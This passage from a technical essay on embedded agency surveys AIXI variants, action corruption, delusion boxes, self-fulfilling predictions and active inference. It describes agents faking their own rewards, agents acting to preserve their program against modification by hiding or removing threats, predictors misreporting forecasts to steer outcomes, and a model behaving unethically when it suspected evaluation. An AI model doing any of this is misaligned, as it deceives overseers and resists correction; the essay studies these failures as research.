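Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, asked it for winning moves against an opponent who played at random, and then retrained it in two rounds on its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. Its score also rose when it moved second, from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had moved first in every game it retrained on.

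When the model moved first, the measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This does not contradict the theory, which predicts only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. But it leaves unclear why the scores improved, since training on stronger games could help a model in other ways.

Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might deliberately preserve this kind of error as a safety measure. A powerful model that underestimated its ability to carry out certain complex plans would be less likely to attempt them.

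### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to prove that a one-step planner will do nearly as well as possible if it is nearly certain about its own policy. He assumed that the environment is deterministic and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With υ again standing for the true distribution over histories, the theorem claims that for any margin ε there is some δ above zero such that, if

ρ(h) ≥ (1 − δ) · υ(h) for every history h

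then the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible value. The premise is a grain of truth with a constant close to 1. It says that the agent knows what it will do, but not that what it will do is any good, so it does not assume the conclusion.

The proof has to show that the agent neither greatly overestimates nor greatly underestimates the value of its actions. Large overestimates are easier to rule out, because no policy can have a higher value than the best one. For underestimates, Wyeth splits the agent's forecast into an accurate part with weight 1 − δ and a remainder with weight δ. The remainder can lower an estimate by at most δ. He then replaces the value of continuing with the value of the best next action, since the agent always picks the action it rates highest. He repeats this for each later step, and each repetition lowers the estimate by at most another δ.

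Wyeth later added a note to the proof saying that this replacement is invalid. The agent may greatly underestimate the value of actions it would not take, so the action it rates highest may not be the best one. He thinks a specially chosen reflective oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

The sink-or-swim figures support his doubt. The agent on the shore gave the true hypothesis a weight of 0.98, so δ was 0.02, yet it took 0.6 when it could have had 1. A smaller δ makes no difference. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.9998 and the others have 0.0001 each, p is still 0.5.

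It would be enough to make the stronger assumption that the agent's forecasts of what follows are within δ of the truth after every action, including those it would not take. A standard argument then limits its loss to 2δ / (1 − γ). On the shore, an agent with a δ of 0.02 would expect to swim with probability at least 0.98, and would jump. This assumption is not circular either, because it concerns the agent's self-knowledge, not the quality of its choices. But the agent cannot gain this knowledge by watching itself, since it never sees what it would do after actions it does not take.

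The agent must also keep trusting itself as it learns. In a deterministic environment, percepts never count against the true hypothesis, but the agent's own actions can. It chooses randomly between actions it rates equally, and an unlucky series of choices may fit another hypothesis better. The part of the theorem that guarantees good behaviour at all times therefore also assumes that there is only ever one best action.

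### Conditions on actions off the usual path

Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI was "reasonable off-policy". Meulemans and colleagues use a similar condition, which they call "sensibly off-policy". It concerns the agent's shortfall,

G(h) = V*(h) − V(h)

where V* is the value of planning perfectly with the agent's environment model, and V is the value the agent expects given its self-model. From some time onwards, averaged over histories h, the condition requires

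maxₐ E[ G(h a e) ] ≤ (1 + α) · E[ G(h a′ e) ]

where a′ is the action the agent takes and α is a positive number below 1/γ − 1. If γ is 0.9, α must be below about 0.11. The average shortfall after the worst departure can then be at most about 11 per cent larger than the shortfall after the agent's usual action.

The agent's near-optimality follows quickly from this. Once the self-model predicts the agent's actions accurately, the shortfall now is at most γ times the largest shortfall that any action could lead to at the next step. By the condition, that is at most γ(1 + α) times the next shortfall on the usual path. This factor is below 1, and no shortfall exceeds 1, so applying the inequality n times gives

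average G ≤ [ γ(1 + α) ]ⁿ

When γ is 0.9 and α is 0.05, the bound falls to about 0.003 at a hundred steps, and n can be as large as we like.

Wyeth objects that the condition in the Self-AIXI paper "essentially assumes the conclusion". The version that Meulemans and colleagues use does this in sink or swim. On any single day, an agent that stays ashore has nothing left to decide, so its shortfall after staying is zero. The condition then requires the shortfall after jumping to be zero too. The agent therefore satisfies the condition only if p is 1, which means that it already trusts itself to swim.

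In other cases the condition is weaker than the conclusion, because it allows a large shortfall after an unusual action as long as there is a similar shortfall on the usual path. But the proof relies heavily on the condition, so it is only as useful as the reasons for thinking the condition holds. Wyeth and colleagues note that no one has shown that the original condition holds for any combination of policy and environment classes.

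Catt and colleagues conjectured that their condition would hold for all reasonable classes, with perhaps a few exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this using a prior that favours short programs. A program's length depends on the programming language, and they designed a language in which some of the shortest programs describe an agent that always chooses "up". The resulting self-model gives "up" a probability close to 1, even after the agent has chosen "down" k times in a row. An agent that plans only k steps would therefore expect to turn back after k steps down, and would undervalue any reward further on. The construction builds on *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which concerns priors that stop an agent from exploring its environment by making it expect harm there.

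Nobody would choose this language for a real agent, so the counterexample does not show that the failure is common. But a similar counterexample exists for every fixed k.

Meulemans and colleagues can drop the condition if k grows without limit. The agent then eventually plans any given distance ahead, and its doubts about what it will do after that matter less and less. This solution moves back towards sequential planning, and so towards assuming that the agent will control its later actions, although it does not assume the conclusion. Like the equilibrium results described earlier, it guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs.

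### Actions the agent is nearly certain it will not take

An agent can go wrong in the same way when it has no later actions to predict. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent that knows its own program chooses between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note by looking for proofs of what each choice would earn. It may prove that if it takes the ten it will get nothing, and so take the five. The proof is then sound, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

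A predictor that gives every action some probability avoids this, but a very small probability can cause a similar mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent is faulty. A faulty agent takes the ten half the time and destroys it. A sound agent takes the ten only by accident, with probability one in a million, and gets the full $10. If the agent conditions on taking the ten, the probability that it is sound is

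0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.00005) ≈ 0.02

The ten then seems to be worth about 20 cents, so the agent takes the five. A sound agent keeps taking the ten only by accident. Wyeth expects that an agent reading its own source code would become certain of its decisions. He leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of an action close to zero.

Forced exploration keeps the probability from falling so low. If a sound agent takes the ten at random 1 per cent of the time, the probability that it is sound, given that it takes the ten, rises to 0.995, and the ten seems to be worth $9.95. Any exploration rate above 0.005 per cent would make the ten look better than the five. On the shore, a single forced jump would be enough, because the agent would swim and refute the hypothesis that it would sink. Wyeth also uses forced exploration in a result about agents whose actions may be altered,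 and admits to "smuggling in a free exploration rate".

An agent that keeps exploring will keep failing some of the time. If it gives up at random on 1 per cent of its strokes, it completes a ten-stroke crossing only 90 per cent of the time. Exploration may also not help an agent that has to learn from someone else's history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that its agent, AIQI, can fail in this setting at any exploration rate, even where a successful policy exists. AIXI succeeds in this setting whenever any policy can.

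The results of an accidental action may also differ from those of a deliberate one, for example if someone who can inspect the agent rewards only deliberate choices. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) discusses environments that can bias an agent's rewards based on how likely the agent thinks it is to make a given decision. This cannot happen to AIXI, because rewards in its framework cannot depend on that probability, but it can happen to an agent that is part of its environment.

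Another reply is to randomise according to how good each action looks, for instance by taking each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/0.1). On the shore, where staying is worth 0.6 and jumping seems to be worth 0.5, the agent would jump on 27 per cent of days and soon learn that it swims. But this rule gives very little probability to an action that looks much worse. If the agent values the five at 5 and the ten at 0.2, it will take the ten less than once in 10²⁰ choices. A reflective oracle's random choices do not help in either case, because they occur only when the agent rates two actions equally.

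The agent could also treat its action as an intervention, which gives it no evidence about whether it is faulty (the hidden state here). The chance of a fault then stays at 1 in 10,000 while the agent considers the ten, so the ten is worth just under $10. This holds however unlikely the agent is to take the ten, as long as the model specifies what would happen if it did.

On the shore, intervening helps only if the agent's doubt comes from treating the jump as evidence about itself. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, an agent that intervenes keeps its weight on the true hypothesis when it considers jumping, so p is 0.99 and it jumps. Suppose instead that there are only two hypotheses, with equal weights. Both give jumping the same small probability, but one predicts that the agent would then swim and the other that it would sink. Then p is 0.5 whether the agent conditions or intervenes.

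Whether Self-AIXI would jump may therefore depend on whether it updates its self-model on the action it is considering. Wyeth notes that the paper by Catt and colleagues is inconsistent on this point, though he thinks they intend the update.

Intervening also requires someone to specify the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that two models can assign the same probabilities to every action and percept but lead a causal agent to different decisions. If the modeller treats uncertainty about a hidden fact as randomness in the environment, the causal agent behaves exactly like one that conditions on its next action. They consider it an open question how to decide, in general, which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. Meulemans and colleagues chose conditioning for their own agents partly because today's sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

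## When something outside alters the agent's actions or observations

So far, we have assumed that the world receives the action the agent selects and that the agent's percepts reach it unaltered. A physical agent can't rely on either assumption, because it is "made of parts that can be modified", as Demski and Garrabrant put it. A side channel may change its actions, and the agent itself may be able to change its own observations.

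### The anvil objection

Critics of AIXI argue that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Bensinger (2014) defends this objection in *The Problem with AIXI*. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes it as a machine inside the world, so none predicts that damaging that machine would change how AIXI chooses.

Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI's framework leaves some probability for the percepts to end. But Bensinger argues that AIXI will not expect them to end when the anvil lands, because a program with a special rule for stopping is longer than one that continues as before. If the rule takes 20 bits, the hypothesis that includes it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same hypothesis without it. Both predict the same percepts until the anvil lands, so earlier experience cannot change the ratio of their weights.

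The supporter in the dialogue suggests lowering AIXI's reward whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn which dangers its trainers notice rather than which ones exist. It would also see that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, so it would have reason to test the cliff when nobody is there. Another suggestion is to tamper harmlessly with AIXI's hardware, for instance by holding a magnet to a fuse to slow its right arm. Bensinger expects AIXI to learn that damage weakens its arm but to keep believing that its decisions are separate from the machine. It might then expect to affect the world in some other way once its body is gone.

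The supporter also points out that any learner has trouble predicting a kind of event it has never experienced, and that people cannot learn by trial and error that a fall is fatal. But Bensinger notes that people see others die or suffer brain damage, and draw conclusions about themselves because they believe they are similar to those others. AIXI can learn what anvils do to people and computers, but it has no hypothesis in which it is one of those computers.

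### The Heating Up game

A machine can also affect its own results just by running. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It may take one prize or crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very large amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent therefore gets 1 for taking a single prize and 10 for cracking the box, but 0 for either action if it overheats.

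The reward depends on both the agent's action and how the agent works it out. Two agents might both crack the box, but one might get 10 because its hardware stayed cool while the other got nothing. In Hutter's framework, an environment responds only to actions, so it cannot respond differently to these two agents. Soares concludes that no environment in the framework captures the game.

Wyeth considers this a poor example of what AIXI cannot learn. If a practical version of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it can learn their effects. If it doesn't, the game is arguably unfair, but the agent could still learn from similar situations that it will heat up. Which case applies depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent. Soares and Wyeth can both be right, since an agent may learn to predict that it will overheat without being able to consider what would have happened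 if it had computed differently.

In Wyeth's revised game, the heat makes the hardware take actions the agent did not intend. AIXI cannot learn to expect this, because it plans its later actions rather than predicting them.

### Action corruption

Wyeth represents such interference by an action corruption function, f. Let a be the action that the agent selects after history h, and a′ the action that reaches the world. Then

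f(a′ | h, a)

is the probability that a′ reaches the world when the agent selects a. It may depend on any earlier actions and percepts. If the agent's policy is π, the world in effect meets a different policy:

π_f(a′ | h) = Σₐ f(a′ | h, a) · π(a | h)

Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with a simple case, a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 1 for entering a room and working properly. Inside, radiation replaces its action 30 per cent of the time with one that costs 10. Entering is then worth

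0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3

and the robot would do better to stay out, which is worth 0.

If the robot runs AIXI and its history records the actions that reached the world, it will keep going in. After 100 visits, the history contains about 70 proper actions, each followed by a reward of 1, and about 30 faulty actions, each followed by a loss of 10. AIXI learns that proper actions lead to a reward of 1 and faulty ones lead to a loss of 10. It plans to act properly on the next visit, so it expects a reward of 1. Its forecast of the next percept given the recorded action is right every time, yet it loses 2.3 per visit on average.

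### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant of AIXI, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, that recalculates the actions it selected. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, AIXI is deterministic, so its percepts determine which actions it selected. The first selection follows from the prior alone, the second follows from the first selection and the first percept, and so on. At each step, hardened AIXI recalculates these selections and uses them in place of the actions actually executed.

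The robot's history now shows 100 visits on which it selected the proper action, with a reward of 1 on about 70 of them and a loss of 10 on about 30. The robot learns that selecting the proper action in this room is worth about −2.3, and it stops going in. In effect, it treats the radiation as part of the environment. For a single step, the environment it learns is

μ_f(e | h a) = Σ f(a′ | h, a) · μ(e | h a′), summed over a′

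If f and μ are both computable, so is the environment μ_f that combines them. AIXI's hypotheses therefore include μ_f, and the usual convergence theorem applies to it.

Hardened AIXI could also learn from harmless tampering. If it can watch its arm while engineers interfere with its hardware, it will give more weight to hypotheses in which physical damage stops its selections from taking effect. A general law of this kind would also cover damage from an anvil. Tampering teaches this better than a trainer's punishment does, because the loss of control is real and does not depend on anyone watching. The agent may learn to leave the anvil alone even though it still has no hypothesis that the machine produces its selections.

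The method fails if the damage reaches the stored percepts or the recalculation itself. It can also fail for a practical approximation whose choices improve with more computing time, because the agent may later recalculate a better action than the one it originally selected and mistake its own earlier error for interference.

### Learning the corruption by predicting actions

An agent that chooses only its next action and predicts the rest can learn about the radiation without recalculating anything. Its self-model learns from the actions that reached the world, so it comes to predict the combined result of the agent's choices and the interference.

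Suppose such a robot gives a weight of 0.8 to the hypothesis that it will always act properly in the room, and 0.2 to the truth. Entering seems to be worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2.3) = 0.34

so it goes in. Each proper action makes it more confident, but the first faulty action rules out the harmless hypothesis. Entering is then worth −2.3, and the robot never goes in again. On average it makes 3.3 visits and loses 7.7 in total, whereas AIXI loses 2.3 on every visit for as long as it operates.

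This robot learns by treating its own action as evidence, which was the imitating predictor's mistake in the two-door game. The inference is sound here because radiation helps cause the faulty action, whereas the position of the right door had no effect on which door the imitator sampled. If the robot treated the faulty action as an intervention, it would learn nothing from it, because the penalty for a faulty action is 10 under both hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions, so it avoids auto-suggestive delusions but also overlooks the radiation. Hardened AIXI can avoid both errors because it treats its selections as inputs and can learn from its percepts what its body actually did.

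The self-predicting agent assumes that the action it is about to take will reach the world unaltered, so it cannot correct for interference with that action. Suppose crossed wires always swap left and right. An agent that wants to go left will select left and go right, however often this happens, while hardened AIXI would learn to select right. Wyeth finds the self-predicting agent's behaviour fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action an agent would want to take if it had control. The agent can learn to expect wrong turns at later junctions, and so avoid them, but it will still go the wrong way at the junction in front of it.

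Wyeth describes two kinds of interference that do not cause this problem. In one, the agent's selection makes no difference to what happens, so every selection is equally good. In the other, the interference is random noise. If there are n actions and each unselected action has a probability δ of replacing the selected one, then selecting a is worth

(1 − nδ) · Q(a) + δ · Σ Q(b), summed over all actions b

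The second term is the same for every selection, so the best action is also the best one to select as long as δ is below 1/n, the limit Wyeth sets. With crossed wires, n is 2 and δ is 1, so the first term becomes −Q(a) and the agent's ranking is backwards.

### When the agent's estimates converge

Wyeth also claims that, under certain conditions, the self-predicting agent will come to estimate the value of every action correctly. The environment, the agent's policy and the corruption function must all be computable with a reflective oracle. The agent then has a grain of truth, so it learns to predict the histories that its corrupted policy produces.

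As with AIXI, this guarantees nothing about actions that never occur. Wyeth therefore assumes that the corruption function always gives every action at least some fixed positive probability. Each action then keeps occurring by accident, and the agent's estimate of its value approaches the true value under continued interference. In the limit, the agent selects an action whose value is within any chosen margin of the best.

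Wyeth calls the example contrived, and the added condition is strong. The radiation case does not meet it, because nothing alters the robot's actions outside the contaminated rooms. The condition is also dangerous if a fatal action is always available. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping the anvil at each step has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000.

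### The delusion box

An agent's observations can also change on their way in. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an agent that can alter them itself, using what they call a delusion box. The box is a function d that rewrites each observation before the agent receives it:

o = d(oᵉ)

Here oᵉ is what the world sends and o is what the agent sees. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program for d to the box. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists, and ask whether each of four kinds of agent would use it.

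A reinforcement learner tries to maximise the reward that it receives as part of each observation. It can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

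If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

A goal-seeking agent tries to produce observations that count as reaching its goal, and the value of success halves with each step. If it can reach the goal in ten steps without the box, or fake it with three observations from the box, it will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is about 0.8 per cent. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it will use the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

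The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns nothing more about the world from observations it has programmed itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments". Hibbard (2012) remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. For example, the argument about knowledge-seeking applies to an agent that already knows the true environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard also notes that the arguments do not depend on how the agent computes its predictions.

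An agent can use the delusion box without being deluded about its own influence. The reinforcement learner correctly predicts that it will see a reward of 1 if it programs the box to show that reward. It may also know that it has left its designers' task undone, because it only needs to replace the reward and can still see everything else. The fault is in its goal, under which a faked reward is worth as much as an earned one. A better predictor would not correct the goal, and might lead the agent to discover the box sooner. By contrast, the robot in the contaminated room has a sound goal but expects to earn 1 from an action worth −2.3, and a better model would keep it out.

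### Environments that can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's program. The environment returns the program, possibly altered, as part of each observation, and a separate, infinitely fast device runs it. When the agent evaluates an action, it works out what the program then in place would choose at each later step, rather than assuming that it will make those choices itself. Unlike AIXI, it can therefore represent the possibility that an event in the world will turn it into a different agent.

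Ring and Orseau consider a reinforcement learner whose program the environment can replace only with a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The delusion box gives the agent the maximum reward for as long as its original program survives, but the agent could lose that program by using the box carelessly. An optimal agent therefore acts exactly as if its only goal were to preserve the program. While doing this, it still receives true information about the world.

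Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their observations to benefit from the box, so they cannot see threats coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might make itself safe before using the box by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

Wanting to survive can prevent an agent from learning. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose only goal is to survive will eventually stop trying that action for good. If the danger later disappears, the agent will never find out.

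### Defining utility on the inferred environment

Hibbard proposes to remove the incentive to use the box by changing what the agent values. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of the environment according to that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over z

where q is the most probable model given the history, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. An agent that values John Smith's health would therefore judge its success by how healthy Smith probably is, and not by whether its camera shows him looking well.

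In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three hidden true-or-false variables. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that one departs from it 1 per cent of the time. The agent can also overwrite its own observations, as with a delusion box.

While the agent watches the environment, it can always work out the value it has to match. If it overwrites its observations, it has to rely on the rule, and its errors build up. After 70 unseen steps, its best guess would be right only about 72 per cent of the time. The agent can foresee this from its model, so it does not overwrite its observations.

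Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples, not a proof that any broad class of agents would avoid the box. The incentive to keep observing also depends on uncertainty. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs observations to know what is happening, so it gains no extra utility from them.

Connecting the goal to the model is also difficult. The designer has to specify the goal before the agent has learned anything, and Hibbard assumes that some algorithm will match the specification to a structure in the learned model. If it finds no match, the agent fails or has to keep searching. Soares does not discuss Hibbard's proposal, but he explains why the match may be hard to find. He imagines the goal of creating as much diamond as possible, which seems easy to define because diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But the agent's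 model may be a program that contains nothing labelled "atom". If the program describes quantum mechanics, whatever corresponds to atoms may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

Soares nevertheless agrees that an agent's goals have to be about more than its observations. He describes an agent that gets reward when its camera shows smiling faces, and so puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. He sees no general fix for this as long as the reward depends only on what the agent senses.

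Hibbard's agent avoids deceiving itself because it has learned which of its own actions overwrite its observations. This does not protect it if someone else alters its observations from the start. If a filter makes John Smith look healthy in every image the agent receives, the simplest model that fits the images may be one in which he is healthy. The agent will then predict its observations correctly but misjudge how its actions affect Smith. More images through the same filter will not correct the error, but a separate source of information about his health might.

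## Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor can influence the world through its forecasts alone, even if its designers meant it only to observe. When people respond to a forecast, the forecast works as an action, and the predictor may predict the effects incorrectly.

Let p be the probability that the predictor announces for some event, and let f(p) be the event's actual probability after the announcement. The forecast is accurate if

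f(p) = p

and a value of p that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. Suppose that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p for a trusted forecast that a restaurant will be full. Announcing 90 per cent keeps so many guests at home that the real chance is 18 per cent, while announcing 10 per cent raises it to 82 per cent. Only a forecast of 50 per cent is accurate.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that if f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point, where the announced probability p equals the event's resulting probability f(p). There is exactly one if f(p) always changes by less than p does. An event that happens exactly when the announced probability is below 1/2 has no accurate forecast, because f jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2 and never equals p. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by randomising.

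If a forecast encourages what it predicts, there may be several fixed points, each a forecast that would come true if made. The essay *Predictors as Agents* gives the example of a predictor in an AI laboratory where Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he tries to make peace, and she supports him.

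For a numerical example, suppose that announcing p makes an event happen with probability

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The solutions to f(p) = p are 0, 1/2 and 1. All three forecasts are accurate, so a predictor that aims only at accuracy could announce any of them, and more data about f would not help it choose. It still needs to know f, including how the world would respond to forecasts it never makes. If it treated the event's probability as independent of the forecast and estimated it at 0.9, it would announce 0.9 and the event would happen 97 per cent of the time.

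### What a scoring rule rewards

Developers often train predictors with a logarithmic score, which pays log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. This score is strictly proper. In other words, when a forecast cannot affect the event, a predictor expects its highest score from announcing exactly what it believes. At a fixed point, the expected score is

p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

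When a forecast of p makes the event's probability p, its expected logarithmic score is 0 if p is 0 or 1, and −0.69 if p is 1/2. The score is therefore higher for certainty than for a coin toss, but it is the same whether the forecast makes the event certain or impossible. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The expected score is −0.33 at both 10 and 90 per cent, although the bank's customers would be better off with the lower chance of a run.

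Other proper scores favour one outcome. For example, one rule pays 2p − p² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. Its expected scores at the fixed points 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0, 0.25 and 1, so it rewards the predictor for making the event happen. Oesterheld, Treutlein and Hudson, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, prove that no strictly proper rule is neutral. For any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, either every higher fixed point or every lower one has a better expected score.

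The forecast with the highest expected score may not be a fixed point. Suppose announcing a forecast p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p, so the only accurate forecast is 0.7. Announcing 0.7 has an expected logarithmic score of −0.611. Announcing 0.77 raises the event's probability to about 0.72 and has a higher expected score of −0.603. Overstating the probability lowers the score slightly, but making the event easier to predict raises it by more.

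Oesterheld, Treutlein and Hudson compare such a predictor to a trader who holds many contracts that pay out if a certain candidate wins. The trader may buy more at a loss if the purchase improves the candidate's chances, because that makes the earlier contracts more valuable. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the best forecast. For smooth functions f drawn at random under mild assumptions, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. In the example with 3p² − 2p³, the logarithmic score favours accurate forecasts, but only because 0 and 1 earn the highest possible score.

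A predictor that announces 0.77 here is dishonest but not deluded. It correctly models that the event will have a probability of 0.72 and that its announcement helps to cause this. Like the agent that programs a delusion box to show it rewards, it models its influence correctly but uses that influence for the wrong purpose.

With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a different proper rule, but the penalty for a misreport then varies enormously with the true probability. To keep the error within one percentage point when f has a slope of at most 0.25, the rule that Oesterheld, Treutlein and Hudson construct would penalise the same small misreport about 270,000 times as heavily at a true probability of 75 per cent as at 25 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for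 all functions with a given limit on their slope.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson change the training instead of the rule. The training procedure treats the event's probability as given and adjusts only the forecast to match it, so it doesn't reward the predictor for influencing the event. If the predictor's first forecast in the example above is 0.77, its next forecasts are about 0.72, 0.704 and 0.701, converging on 0.7.

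When there are several fixed points, the starting point can determine which one this process reaches. With f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, a predictor that starts at 0.55 is above 0.999 and one that starts at 0.45 is below 0.001 after eight rounds. A forecast of exactly 1/2 is accurate, but any small deviation from it grows.

*Predictors as Agents* originally concluded that a powerful predictor would steer the world towards the fixed point on which it scores best, but its author has since retracted this. Suppose a generative model gives a 70 per cent probability to forecast A and 30 per cent to forecast B, and each comes true if the model produces it. The model's future training data then contain A 70 per cent of the time, so training does not push it to produce B more often, even if B is easier to predict well. The author now expects the model's learning bias to determine which fixed point it reaches,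 probably the simpler one. Such a model would still influence the world, but it would not choose forecasts to improve its score.

### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

If holding a belief can make it true, an agent may not need a separate category of actions. In *FixDT*, an essay on fixed-point decision theory, Demski imagines connecting a robot's motor directly to p, the probability the robot assigns to the motor running. If the motor responds according to 3p² − 2p³, it turns on when the robot is sure it will run and stays off when the robot is sure it won't. The robot decides by choosing the belief with the highest expected utility among the fixed points, which are the values of p that the formula leaves unchanged.

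*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) keeps the idea that actions are beliefs but drops the utility function. It defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action because an actuator, such as an arm, makes it true whenever the predictor believes it.

This definition is too broad as stated. Rain is more likely when a good forecaster believes it will rain, because the forecaster has seen the clouds. A predictor that relied on this correlation would treat the weather as one of its actions, much as the imitating predictor wrongly treated its guess about a door as evidence. The test must treat the belief as an intervention, because the belief has to cause its own truth.

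Even then, the definition does not separate actions from their consequences. "I will be hydrated" may also come true whenever the predictor believes it, but only because the predictor then drinks. The essay's appendix therefore takes the smallest set of beliefs that each make themselves true and together screen off the predictor's other beliefs from the actuator (a Markov blanket). Anyone who knew the beliefs in this set could predict what the arm would do without knowing the predictor's other beliefs. "I grab the glass" belongs in the set if the arm responds to it, and "I will be hydrated" is then unnecessary.

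The essay defines a goal as a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on the predictor's actions. "I will be hydrated" is therefore a goal. "The sun will rise" is not, because it does not depend on those actions, and neither is "I will freeze", because the predictor considers it unlikely.

The author admits that this leaves out long-term goals that seem improbable at first, such as an Olympic medal, which few champions can have expected from childhood. The author proposes a persistent bias towards believing that such a goal will be achieved, strong enough that beliefs about diet and exercise adjust to fit it. But the essay doesn't give a full mathematical model of how this would work, or of how parts of a predictor could predict one another without circularity. The definition also seems to count side effects as goals. "There will be a dirty glass in the sink" is probable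 and depends on drinking the water, but nobody drinks for that reason.

The essay cites tests by Google DeepMind's interpretability team as evidence that language models work this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial, and when it thought it was being evaluated, it still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. The essay attributes this to the model continuing the story in the way that fitted best. But an agent with ordinary goals might behave the same way if it thought nothing real was at stake, so these tests do not show that the model has no goals apart from its predictions.

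### Acting by predicting success

The idea that agents act by making predictions comes largely from active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems of humans and AIs, explains the theory in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and tries to reduce the error in its predictions. If it predicts the feeling of a cup of tea in the hand and the hand is empty, it can reduce the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup.

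Active inference relies on fixed priors, which are beliefs that evidence does not change, to stop the brain from simply giving up the prediction. In Kulveit's example, evolution may have fixed the belief that the body is warm, so a cold person cannot learn to expect to be cold. Over time the person also learns to predict wearing a jacket outdoors, and this learned belief works as a goal.

Filan objected that the brain could reduce the error by looking at a picture of a hand holding a cup. Kulveit replied that a static picture would rarely fit the rest of what the brain predicts, but conceded that a good enough illusion can deceive people. When an experimenter strokes a rubber hand and a person's hidden real hand at the same time, the person begins to treat the rubber hand as their own. Kulveit thinks neuroscientists largely agree that the brain predicts its inputs, but disagree more about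 whether the same machinery produces actions.

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo draws on this work to propose that an agent's goals resemble its model of the world, except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function can give a number to every possible outcome, but an architect may have a detailed idea of one cathedral and no way to score all the others. The architect works by reducing the difference between the building and the ideal. Ngo thinks this describes agents best when they are already close to the goal. A student who wants to run a large company is still far from that goal and must first choose between careers, although Ngo suggests that people make even such choices to maintain a particular picture of themselves. He acknowledges that the idea is still vague, partly because he does not know exactly what a world-model is.

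Predicting a desired outcome does not automatically produce the best action for achieving it. In *Agents as webs of beliefs*, Ngo gives the example of a runner who has a 36 per cent chance of winning a race after a month's training and a 4 per cent chance without it. The runner initially expects to train with probability 0.25, so the overall chance of winning is 12 per cent. Kulveit describes action as asking what the muscles would most likely do, given that the desired future comes about. Asked about training, the same question gives

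P(train | win) = (0.36 × 0.25) / 0.12 = 0.75

A runner who followed this forecast would train only three times out of four, although training is always better. The card player made the same error by opening with a heart too often. Repeating the calculation helps here too, and starting from 0.75 raises the answer to 0.96.

### When optimism becomes a delusion

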